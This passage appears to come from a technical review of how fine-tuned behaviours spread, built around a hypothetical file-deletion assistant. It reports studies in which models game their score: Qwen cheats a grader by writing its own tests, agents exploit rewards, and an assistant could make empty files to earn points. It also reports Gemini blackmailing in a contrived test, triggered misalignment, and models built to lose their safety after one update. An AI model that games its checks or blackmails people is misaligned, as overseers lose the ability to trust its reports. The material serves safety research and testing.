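Stopping one behaviour from spreading is harder when another should still spread. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested this with nine datasets, each combining a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. In one, the answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the aim was to keep only the French. A KL penalty on neutral instructions did worst overall of the four existing methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each dataset. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had found that a simple KL penalty on alignment data beat more sophisticated methods, though with some loss of capability. Riché and colleagues argue that such penalties look good in tests where any generalisation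 counts as a failure, because they limit both wanted and unwanted generalisation.

### Restricting the weights

A trainer could instead penalise changes to the weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains why this protects a model's existing knowledge less well than a KL penalty, which acts directly on the model's answers. A weight penalty limits the size of each change, whether or not the change interferes with facts the model already knows. This fits the proof by Awasthi and colleagues, in which a small movement in a shared direction can cause a lot of spillover.

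Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested two common ways of restricting weights. One was weight decay, which continually shrinks the trained weights, and the other was to use a smaller LoRA rank. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers on the trained topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$. The results lay close to a line:

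$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly unsafe answers on the other topic increase as the model learns the trained behaviour. Weight decay and LoRA rank barely changed the slope. They reduced the spread to the other topic mainly by making the model learn less.

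Training only three neighbouring layers of the network did change the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Mukherjee and colleagues also paired runs that had learned the behaviour equally well. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the trained topic, training the last layers instead of the first typically lowered the rate of unsafe answers on other topics by 28 percentage points. Across all pairs, including those that had learned little, the typical difference was only 2 points.

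This method doesn't work for every behaviour. Excessive agreement with the user spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. The method can also limit useful learning. When the researchers taught a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers gave a shallower slope for other kinds of text and other languages. Training the first layers sometimes spread unsafe advice more widely than training the whole model. The deletion assistant's developer might therefore try the earlier layers, but none of these experiments involved anything like a habit of asking for confirmation.

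### Protecting the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes a theory of how far a behaviour trained under one system prompt will spread to others. In this theory, contexts are nested under a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays without special instructions. A system prompt can add a local persona, such as a merchant or an angel, but the default persona still influences the answers. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, whereas training under an unusual prompt mostly changes the local one.

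In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model.

For a broader test, they trained 120 models, using 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two base models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour had generalised as

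$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under other prompts that don't ask for it. In percentage points, a narrowness of 0 means that the behaviour is equally common under the other prompts, and 100 means that it never leaves the training prompt. The further a prompt's internal activity was from the default before training, the narrower the result tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

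The researchers then added what they call persona-preserving regularisation, a KL penalty measured only under the default prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice with one of four triggers in the system prompt, and tested it on general questions under the trigger and five other prompts.

| Trigger | Misaligned with trigger / other prompts, no penalty | Narrowness | Misaligned with trigger / other prompts, penalty | Narrowness |
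|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% / 49.3% | 11.4 | 61.3% / 4.6% | 56.6 |
| Specific date | 60.8% / 40.3% | 20.5 | 59.5% / 2.1% | 57.4 |
| Rare persona | 67.0% / 27.7% | 39.3 | 61.1% / 2.4% | 58.7 |
| String of digits | 57.1% / 48.8% | 8.2 | 68.8% / 3.3% | 65.4 |

The penalty raised average narrowness from 19.9 to between 56.6 and 65.4. Misalignment with the trigger hardly changed, averaging 61.4% without the penalty and 62.7% with it. Without the penalty, the rare persona was the most confined trigger, as expected from the theory. This is a poor result for anyone trying to remove misalignment, because the model behaves as badly as before when the trigger is present, and an ordinary test is much less likely to reveal the misalignment.

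The penalty worked better in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that the model could fool by writing its own test. Without a penalty, the model cheated on 42–55% of problems, depending on the system prompt. With the penalty applied under the default prompt, it cheated on at most 0.2%, even when tested under the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached without a penalty. An ordinary KL penalty applied under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The result probably differs from the financial-advice experiment because a model in reinforcement learning has to discover a trick before training can reward it, whereas the financial data demonstrated the bad behaviour in every example.

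The theory also suggests how to make a behaviour spread. Before the main training, the researchers used 8,000 web texts to teach a model to respond under an unusual system prompt as it would by default. Behaviours it later learned under the unusual prompt spread more widely in all nine tests. In one, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 to −0.1. This method could help if all the deletion conversations carry one customer's system prompt. But the result concerns transfer between prompts, and gives no reason to expect transfer from deletions to payments.

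In another experiment, the researchers tested which tokens a behaviour depended on by replacing a trained model's internal activity at certain tokens with the original model's. Narrow behaviours depended more on the tokens of the system prompt, and broad ones on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation. This fits the Piggyback Hypothesis, so token-regularised fine-tuning (TReFT), Zhao and colleagues' method of limiting changes at particular tokens, is a remedy for spillover. If the habit of asking spread to payments through the same tokens, limiting changes there could weaken that transfer too.

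### Training the model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt with an added cue as it already answers the plain prompt.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used consistency training to remove the misalignment that an inoculation prompt can still trigger after training. They trained three open models on dangerous extreme-sports advice with an inoculation prompt. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but 28.9–40.4% of their answers with it were misaligned. Next, they collected 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt and trained the model to give those answers with the prompt in front of the questions. Misalignment with the prompt fell to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

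The effect extended to paraphrases and to indirect prompts that suggested a persona. On these, misalignment after the sports training was at most 3%, averaged over the three models. On every test prompt except one, misalignment was at most 4% for models trained on bad medical advice and 2% for those trained on risky financial advice. The strongest general prompt, which told the model to be malicious and evil, still produced noticeable misalignment. The method also requires the trainer to know roughly which cue sets off the behaviour, and to have a model that behaves well without that cue.

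The model can learn to match its outputs or its internal activity. Gautam and colleagues compared output matching with three internal versions, which matched the main stream of activity between layers, the activity inside the feed-forward parts of each layer, or the attention weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The best choice depended on the cue:

- **A short cue:** When a user suggested an answer, output matching left 78% of the resulting bias on average across five models. Matching attention weights left only 2%.
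- **A long conversation:** After a user had rejected 20 answers in a row, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies to everyday requests read as highly distressed. Output matching reduced this to zero, while the internal versions raised it to 85–90%.

Internal matching only works on tokens that appear in both prompts. Adding a suggested answer to a prompt leaves the original question intact, so the question's tokens can be matched. But a plain prompt has no tokens that correspond to 20 rejected answers.

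Consistency training can also have harmful effects in situations it doesn't cover. Training Gemma to stay calm under rejection made it more vulnerable to biographical facts that encouraged it to adopt a harmful historical figure's persona, but only when the facts came after the question. In that case, its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100, whereas it rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came first. Gautam and colleagues suggest that learning to respond calmly had also made the model more willing to play a role when asked, and that it treated facts placed after the question as such a request.

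### Choosing a constraint for the deletion assistant

The right constraint depends on how the assistant fails:

| Failure | Constraint to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Spillover:** it asks before renaming a file | A KL penalty on requests that the user can undo | The penalty preserves the original model's mistakes on those requests |
| **Literalness:** it asks at "delete" but not at "get rid of" | Consistency training on different wordings of the same request | A new wording may change what the assistant should do |
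| **Hidden condition:** it asks only under the training system prompt | Consistency training that carries its replies under that prompt over to other prompts | The developer has to discover the condition first |

Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to copy good behaviour from ordinary prompts to the training prompt. For the hidden condition, the developer would copy it in the other direction, because the assistant behaves well only under the training prompt.

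The developer must also avoid training the assistant to ignore cues that ought to matter. A developer might take "Delete this folder" and "I've checked this folder and approve its deletion" for two wordings of one request, but an assistant trained to treat them alike would ask for approval even when the user had already given it.

A penalty that stops bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training context can also stop good behaviour from spreading. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to ask before deleting files under a company's system prompt, and penalises changes to the default persona to avoid side effects. The assistant might then ask reliably under the company's prompt but delete files without asking under any other. Similarly, if the developer applies a KL penalty on a broad sample of ordinary requests, the sample would probably include payments and bookings. If the original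 model carries these out without asking, the penalty would train the assistant to keep doing so.

The developer can avoid this by sorting the prompts before applying the penalty. The penalised set should include requests to rename files, list folders or move pictures to the Trash, because the original model already handles them without asking, but it should exclude payments and public posts. Sorting uses the developer's knowledge of which actions are irreversible and requires no new replies. The assistant is then free to ask before a payment, but whether it does still depends on what it learned from deletions.

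## Testing what the model has learned

To find out which rule the assistant learned, the developer needs prompts on which the possible rules lead to different behaviour. A sensible order for the tests starts close to the training data and moves outwards:

1. The exact trigger: new requests to delete files, worded like the ones in training.
2. Near variants: the same kind of request in other words or another language, such as "get rid of this folder".
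3. Held-out members of the category: irreversible actions that weren't in the training data, such as payments and public posts.
4. Look-alikes outside the category: requests that resemble the training data but need no confirmation, such as "delete this picture" when the picture only goes to the Trash.
5. Ordinary prompts with cues from the training data, such as a request to rename a file under the training system prompt.

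Testing prompts progressively further from the training data helps to show how far the learned behaviour extends. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, in all twelve settings, misalignment fell as this distance grew. Distance here is the difference between the original model's internal activity on the training prompts and on the test prompts, so similar wording is only a rough guide to it.

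### Reading the results

Suppose the developer measures how often the assistant asks for confirmation and gets these invented rates:

| Test prompts | Asks before training | Asks after training | Increase, as a share of the increase on the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Near variants | 2% | 91% | 93% |
| Held-out members | 2% | 34% | 33% |
| Look-alikes | 2% | 6% | 4% |

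The last column gives the two quantities the developer wants to know:

$$\text{Transfer} = \frac{34 - 2}{98 - 2} = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \text{Spillover} = \frac{6 - 2}{98 - 2} \approx 4\%$$

This assistant has learned to ask before deletions, even without the word "delete", and it hasn't become cautious about everything. But it would carry out about two thirds of the held-out actions without asking, so the developer should add a new kind of irreversible action to the training data rather than more deletion conversations.

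Other patterns suggest other lessons:

| Exact trigger | Near variants | Held-out members | Look-alikes | What the assistant probably learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High if they contain "delete" | Ask at the word "delete" |
| High | High | Low | Low | Ask before deletions |
| High | High | High | Low | Ask before irreversible actions |
| High | High | High | High | Ask before everything |

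An average rate can hide what the assistant has learned. If it asks before 34% of held-out actions overall, it might be asking 87% of the time before dropping a database table, 10% before making a payment and 5% before posting publicly. That would suggest the rule "ask before destroying data". If all three rates were close to 34%, the assistant would more likely have a weak general tendency to ask. The developer should therefore report each kind of action separately and subtract the original model's rate for that kind, since the original model may already ask before some payments.

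Fine-tuning can also change behaviour regardless of what the examples teach. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites evidence that training agents on harmless tasks makes them more likely to carry out harmful instructions. To control for this, Schreiber and Goldstein trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two copies as emergent misalignment. The assistant's developer could train a second copy on the same deletion requests, paired with the original model's own replies. If that copy also asked for confirmation before 6% of look-alikes, the confirmation lesson would not be the cause.

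### Choosing look-alikes and cues

Questions that resemble the training data can reveal problems that general tests miss. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sensible answers about situations where choosing by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. The model's rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 3.4% to 51.1%, but its rate on the standard questions for emergent misalignment rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

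In a similar experiment, models learned to recommend keeping and sharing research data, and then gave the same advice about users' private data. Rewording the test questions reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so a good look-alike should match the training examples in structure as well as vocabulary.

It is hard to guess which side effects to test for. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour each one caused. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the effects of ordinary data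 may be easier to predict. It would still be worth asking a strong model to suggest side effects and testing for those too.

To test the effect of a training cue, developers should compare the model's responses to the same request with and without the cue, as in the Python-string test by Dubiński and colleagues. They should try the training system prompt, the layout of the training conversations and any phrase that most of those conversations share.

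### What a zero proves

Suppose the assistant asks before every one of 100 test payments. If it fails to ask at a true rate $p$, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that fails none of 100 tests could still have a failure rate of about 3%, and one that fails none of 800 could have a rate of about 0.4%. At 0.4%, an assistant that handled 10,000 payments a day would make 40 of them without asking.

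The usual error bar is misleading when the observed rate is zero. The standard error of a rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is zero when $p$ is zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The calculation also assumes 800 separate pieces of evidence. Testers often get 800 answers by asking eight questions 100 times each, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If the assistant reliably asks before paying one particular invoice, the hundredth repetition says almost nothing about a different payment. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses in connection with language models:

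$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 100 answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 800 answers give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Even if none of the answers are failures, the true failure rate could be as high as roughly 11%.

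The same problem affects questions that share material. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the simple one, because the test asked several questions about each passage. Payment requests that differ only in the company and the amount would be related in a similar way.

Adding questions therefore helps more than repeating the same ones. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Taking a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. Miller also recommends giving the two models being compared the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which usually makes the comparison more precise. The developer can do this with the assistant before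 and after training.

The choice of questions can matter as much as their number. The rate of about 20% for GPT-4o trained on insecure code came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance.

### Why one training run isn't enough

All the answers from one fine-tuned model also reflect the chance effects of a single training run, and a different random seed can give a different result, as in the presidents experiment. Besides the two open models that became misaligned with both seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein found three that did so with only one. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), removing one of 1,200 training examples and retraining raised a model's rate of destructive behaviour from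 8.8% to 27.8%.

How much the results vary depends on the pretrained model. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their small models with 14 seeds each, most of the models did consistently well or consistently badly, but whether the borderline ones generalised at all could depend on the fine-tuning seed. A developer with only one pretrained model can't tell whether it is borderline without repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds.

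The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to know. To decide whether to release one model, the developer has to test that model thoroughly, and other runs matter less. To conclude that a dataset produces safe models, the developer has to count each run as one observation. If three runs all pass, the failure rate for future runs could still be as high as 63%, according to the formula for zero failures.

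### When the control group is misaligned

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to reproduce conditional misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. The researcher planned to take a version trained on bad medical advice, train it further on 10,000 helpful conversations and look for leftover misalignment. As a control, the researcher trained the original model on the same helpful conversations, and it became misaligned too.

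The cause was partly a sentence that the researcher hadn't written. When a conversation has no system prompt, Qwen's chat template inserts one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". The sentence was therefore in all 10,000 training conversations. The researcher tested both models with and without it, using 26 questions:

| Model | Misaligned with the sentence | Misaligned without it |
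|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the helpful conversations | 4.99% | 2.08% |

This is a difference-in-differences design. It takes the effect of the sentence on the fine-tuned model and subtracts its effect on the original:

$$(4.99 - 2.08) - (0 - 0) = 2.91 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the sentence made every Qwen model behave worse, the subtraction would remove that effect. The difference measures the sensitivity that fine-tuning added. Two more training runs gave differences of 4.16 and 3.68 points.

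The effect is small, and its size depends on which answers are counted and, even more, on which questions are asked. The rates exclude incoherent answers, which were more common with the sentence, and including them reduces the difference to 1.69 points. The average difference was only 0.04 points on the eight standard questions, compared with 4.19 on 18 practical questions that the researcher wrote, on topics such as driving with grinding brakes.

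The helpful conversations may not have been entirely harmless. They came from a dataset in which people had picked the better of two answers, and sometimes both were bad. An audit flagged about 6% of the chosen answers as harmful. GPT-4.1 had rewritten the last reply in each conversation but not the earlier ones. Another possibility is that the fine-tuning undid some of Qwen's earlier training. The researcher suggests repeating the experiment with cleaner data, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

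Other evidence points to Qwen's default prompt. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing it from harmful training data largely prevented misalignment in a larger Qwen model, although another experimenter still got misalignment after training with an empty system prompt. The assistant's developer should at least print the exact text the model receives, including anything the template adds, and test those additions along with the other cues.

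### Finding which examples carried the lesson

When a test reveals an unwanted behaviour, trying to eliminate it by removing the training examples responsible often fails. In the experiment on destructive agents, a language model searched the training data for destructive actions that a simpler filter had missed and removed the only one it found. The average rate of the behaviour over three seeds was 35.5% before the removal and 41.8% after.

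*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind paper from June 2026, describes a more informative method. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a contrived test. Olmo 3, an open model, did neither, though it may not have been capable enough to attempt blackmail.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned Gemini's pretrained model on them several times, changing only which model wrote the answers. Both behaviours appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they largely did not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. The difference must therefore have come from the answers.

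The next step was to find out which answers mattered. For the doubts about the date, the researchers picked out 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |

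The same pattern appeared for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. Dropping prompts left the model without examples of how to handle dates or role-play, so it seems to have relied on milder signs of the behaviour in Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers gave it examples of a different way to respond.

The explanation for blackmail is less certain than the one for dates, because almost every swap the researchers tried affected the blackmail rate, including one that involved fewer than 1% of the prompts. A third behaviour, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. Google DeepMind presents the results as preliminary and doesn't yet know which properties of the answers passed on the behaviours.

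The assistant's developer can use the same approach. Suppose the assistant asks unnecessarily before renaming files, and the developer suspects that the training conversations about shared folders are the cause. Removing them might change nothing, because the remaining conversations also train it to ask. A better test is to keep the requests and replace the replies with ones in which the assistant goes ahead with any action the user can undo. If the unnecessary questions stop, the developer has found the source and fixed the problem.

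### Are narrowly trained models fair test subjects?

Much of the evidence about generalisation comes from models trained on a single kind of example. Some researchers doubt that these models resemble commercial ones, which learn from many kinds of data at once.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 narrowly trained models with that of the originals, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding the average difference to a model's internal activity as it generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could see these results and send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

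The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the difference from three models. All three predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the traces too weak for the agent to identify the training reliably, but some models learned the intended material less well. Broad chat training left almost no traces.

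Narrow training is a serious problem for anyone testing a tool that searches models for hidden behaviour, because it makes the behaviour too easy to find. Critics also suspect that narrow training produces fragile behaviour that disappears in new contexts. In one toy comparison, a behaviour was more fragile after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

Defenders reply that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so some deployed models are just like the experimental ones. They add that results can extend to other kinds of training when researchers understand the mechanism well enough. They also argue that even the later training of leading models is narrow compared with pretraining and has produced similar faults.

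Both sides have a point. The deletion assistant is itself a narrowly trained model, so experiments on such models are directly relevant to it. They are weaker evidence about how often a large commercial model will pick up the same faults. Studies of mixed training data, such as OpenAI's investigation of the goblins, are better evidence on that question. Ye and colleagues cite another case, a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 that looked ordinary but increased dishonesty.

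The traces could also serve as a test. *Emergent Misalignment Evident in Activations* describes models trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. With only 10% bad advice, the models' internal activity had already moved 45% of the way towards that of a model trained on bad advice alone, but judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the advice was bad. A shift in activity doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, but it can help a developer decide where to test harder.

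### What tests can't guarantee after an update

A perfect score applies only to the weights that the developer tested. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's inputs and outputs, even with unlimited questions, can guarantee good behaviour after further training. In a very general class of networks, a well-behaved network has a counterpart that gives exactly the same outputs but produces a forbidden output after a single training step, which can use harmless data.

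A network with two weights shows how identical models can respond differently to training. The network's output is $w_2 w_1 x$, and both models below take one training step on the same example, with an input of 1 and a target of 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

| Model | $w_1$ and $w_2$ before | Output for 1 | $w_1$ and $w_2$ after | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
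| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| B | 0.1 and 10 | 1 | 1.1 and 10.01 | 11.01 |

Before the update, both models return their input unchanged, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so $w_1$ changes ten times as much in model B. A large network has enough spare weights for such a change to push it towards a particular forbidden answer.

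Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to behave this way. Their version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful requests in one test. After one training step on 32 ordinary instructions, it did so for 8.5%. The same step left the normal Llama model almost unchanged, at 97.3%. When the step used school maths problems, which were unlike the instructions used to build the modified model, that model still gave safe responses 92.3% of the time.

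The proof shows that such models exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces them. *LLM Misalignment Can Be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the research, calls that unlikely. Less extreme cases do occur in models that nobody designed to fail after an update. For example, the behaviour that Lai and colleagues had planted returned during later reinforcement learning.

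The developer should therefore repeat all five kinds of test after every update, including updates unrelated to confirmation. If a customer will fine-tune the assistant further, the developer can first train a spare copy on similar data and test that. This directly tests behaviour after an update, but only for the kind of update the developer tried.

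## When the proxy is also the score

If the developer can't write good replies for every kind of irreversible action, they can train the assistant on simulated tasks and score what it does. Suppose a script gives the assistant a point whenever it asks the user a question before deleting a file. The points are a proxy for the care the developer wants, just as deletions are a proxy for irreversible actions in general.

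In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which could affect the assistant's score.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the score, so it affects every imperfect score. Suppose people rate the assistant's confirmation questions and the developer trains on the top 1%. Some of these questions are excellent, while others were selected because a rater was generous. On average, the selected questions will be worse than their ratings suggest, though still better than the rest.

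In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the score worked. A question that names the files is usually better than a vague one, so the developer might give a point for each file name. This works while questions contain three or ten names, but training could produce a question with 4,000 names, which no user will read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this form as harder to anticipate than regressional error, because the relationship between the score and the question's quality changes sharply outside the familiar range. It compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional error to interpolation.

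Causal Goodhart can occur when the score and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Before training, the assistant may ask mostly when it has looked inside a folder and found something valuable. Looking inside prompts the question and also protects the files. Rewarding the question makes the assistant ask more often but gives it no reason to look. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

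Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The deletion assistant could do something similar by creating hundreds of empty files and asking permission to delete each one. The script would give it a point every time, because the developer had assumed the number of deletions was fixed.

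*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The categories also overlap in reinforcement learning, where an assistant might create empty files because training rewarded it. But they are still useful for choosing a remedy. For example, hiring more raters would reduce the effect of generous moods but wouldn't stop the assistant from creating empty files.

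### What averaging several scores can achieve

In the simplest model of regressional Goodhart, the score $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an unrelated error $E$:

$$M = G + E$$

If $G$ and $E$ both have a variance of 1, then $M$ has a variance of 2, and its correlation with the goal is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Averaging several scores reduces the error, but only the part that differs between them. If $n$ scores share a fraction $s$ of their error variance, the correlation between their average and the goal is

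$$r_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s + \frac{1-s}{n}}}$$

| Scores averaged | Correlation, independent errors | Correlation, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Two scores with independent errors are as good as an unlimited number that share half their error. Shared error is likely in practice. For example, four reward models trained on the same raters' judgements may all favour polite questions, even when politeness has nothing to do with protecting files.

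Adding more triggers or more scores stops helping once the main problem is one they all share. In the earlier example, adding more triggers that all destroyed data did little to make the assistant ask before posting publicly. A second score that fails in different ways, such as a program that checks whether the user's files survived, would help the developer more than a fifth reward model.

The comparison doesn't hold when training optimises the score strongly. Reinforcement learning searches for attempts that score well, including those that do so because of an error, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of conversations doesn't search for cases in which the triggers mislead.

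Suppose that the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution. An attempt that scores $m$ has an expected goal value of $m/2$, so selecting for a higher score still helps, but the expected goal value rises by only half as much as the score. Suppose also that one attempt in 10,000 uses an exploit that adds 10 to the score without affecting the goal. The correlation between score and goal barely falls, from 0.707 to 0.705. The table shows the average goal value of the highest-scoring attempt, where 0 is the value of a typical attempt.

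| Attempts to choose from | Goal value, no exploit | Goal value, rare exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Among 100,000 attempts, about ten use the exploit, and the winner is almost always one of them. The search therefore does no better than picking the best of ten ordinary attempts. If the exploit also damaged the user's files, the winner could be worse than a typical attempt.

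El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimisation depends on how likely very large errors are, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the score too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the error distribution has a long tail. A correlation measured on ordinary attempts is little evidence of how likely very large errors are, as the exploit shows.

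Averaging four scores would reduce the exploit's benefit from 10 to 2.5 if it worked on only one of them. But training could still find an attempt that exploits all four. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

Optimisation can also fail because the model settles on a strategy too early. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid games to text. Each game had a reward that the agent received and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In a boat race, for example, the aim was to complete laps, but GPT-5-mini sometimes moved back and forth between two squares to collect the reward for one of them.

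Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They argue that the models were already good enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, so they stopped exploring before finding a safer one. Similarly, the deletion assistant could earn its points by ending every message with "Shall I continue?" and never try looking inside the folder, even if the script also gave points for looking.

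The prompts didn't explain the purpose of the games, so some of the low hidden scores may reflect confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told a large Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 without any training. A version that reasons before acting reached 48 without that instruction, so the missing instruction wasn't the only cause of the low score.

### When good examples become a score

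Training on a few good examples can also go wrong in this way. Suppose the developer tries to stop the habit of asking from spreading too far by adding 300 conversations in which the assistant handles ordinary requests well. The loss on these conversations is now a score for good behaviour in general, but the model can lower it by learning to handle only those 300.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested this in 2025 with two models that learned something unwanted along with their task:

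- **Medical advice:** Qwen3-8B trained on harmful medical advice, and the aim was to keep its bad behaviour within medicine. The good examples were about 300 general conversations with helpful and harmless replies.
- **Mathematics:** A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained on finding greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, and it always was. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation that the training data never mentioned. It also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly, even about capital cities and medicine. The good examples corrected false claims about capital cities.

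In both cases, the good examples amounted to less than a quarter of the training data and covered only some of the situations in which the unwanted behaviour appeared. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the good examples along with the task, sometimes giving them more weight | With normal weight, no protection for Qwen; with more weight, better general behaviour but weaker learning of the task |
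| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's answers to the good examples' prompts | One of the two best for Qwen, and promising for Gemma |
| Internal matching | Penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the good examples | Promising for Gemma |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that overlaps with the gradient for the good examples | Best balance for Gemma |
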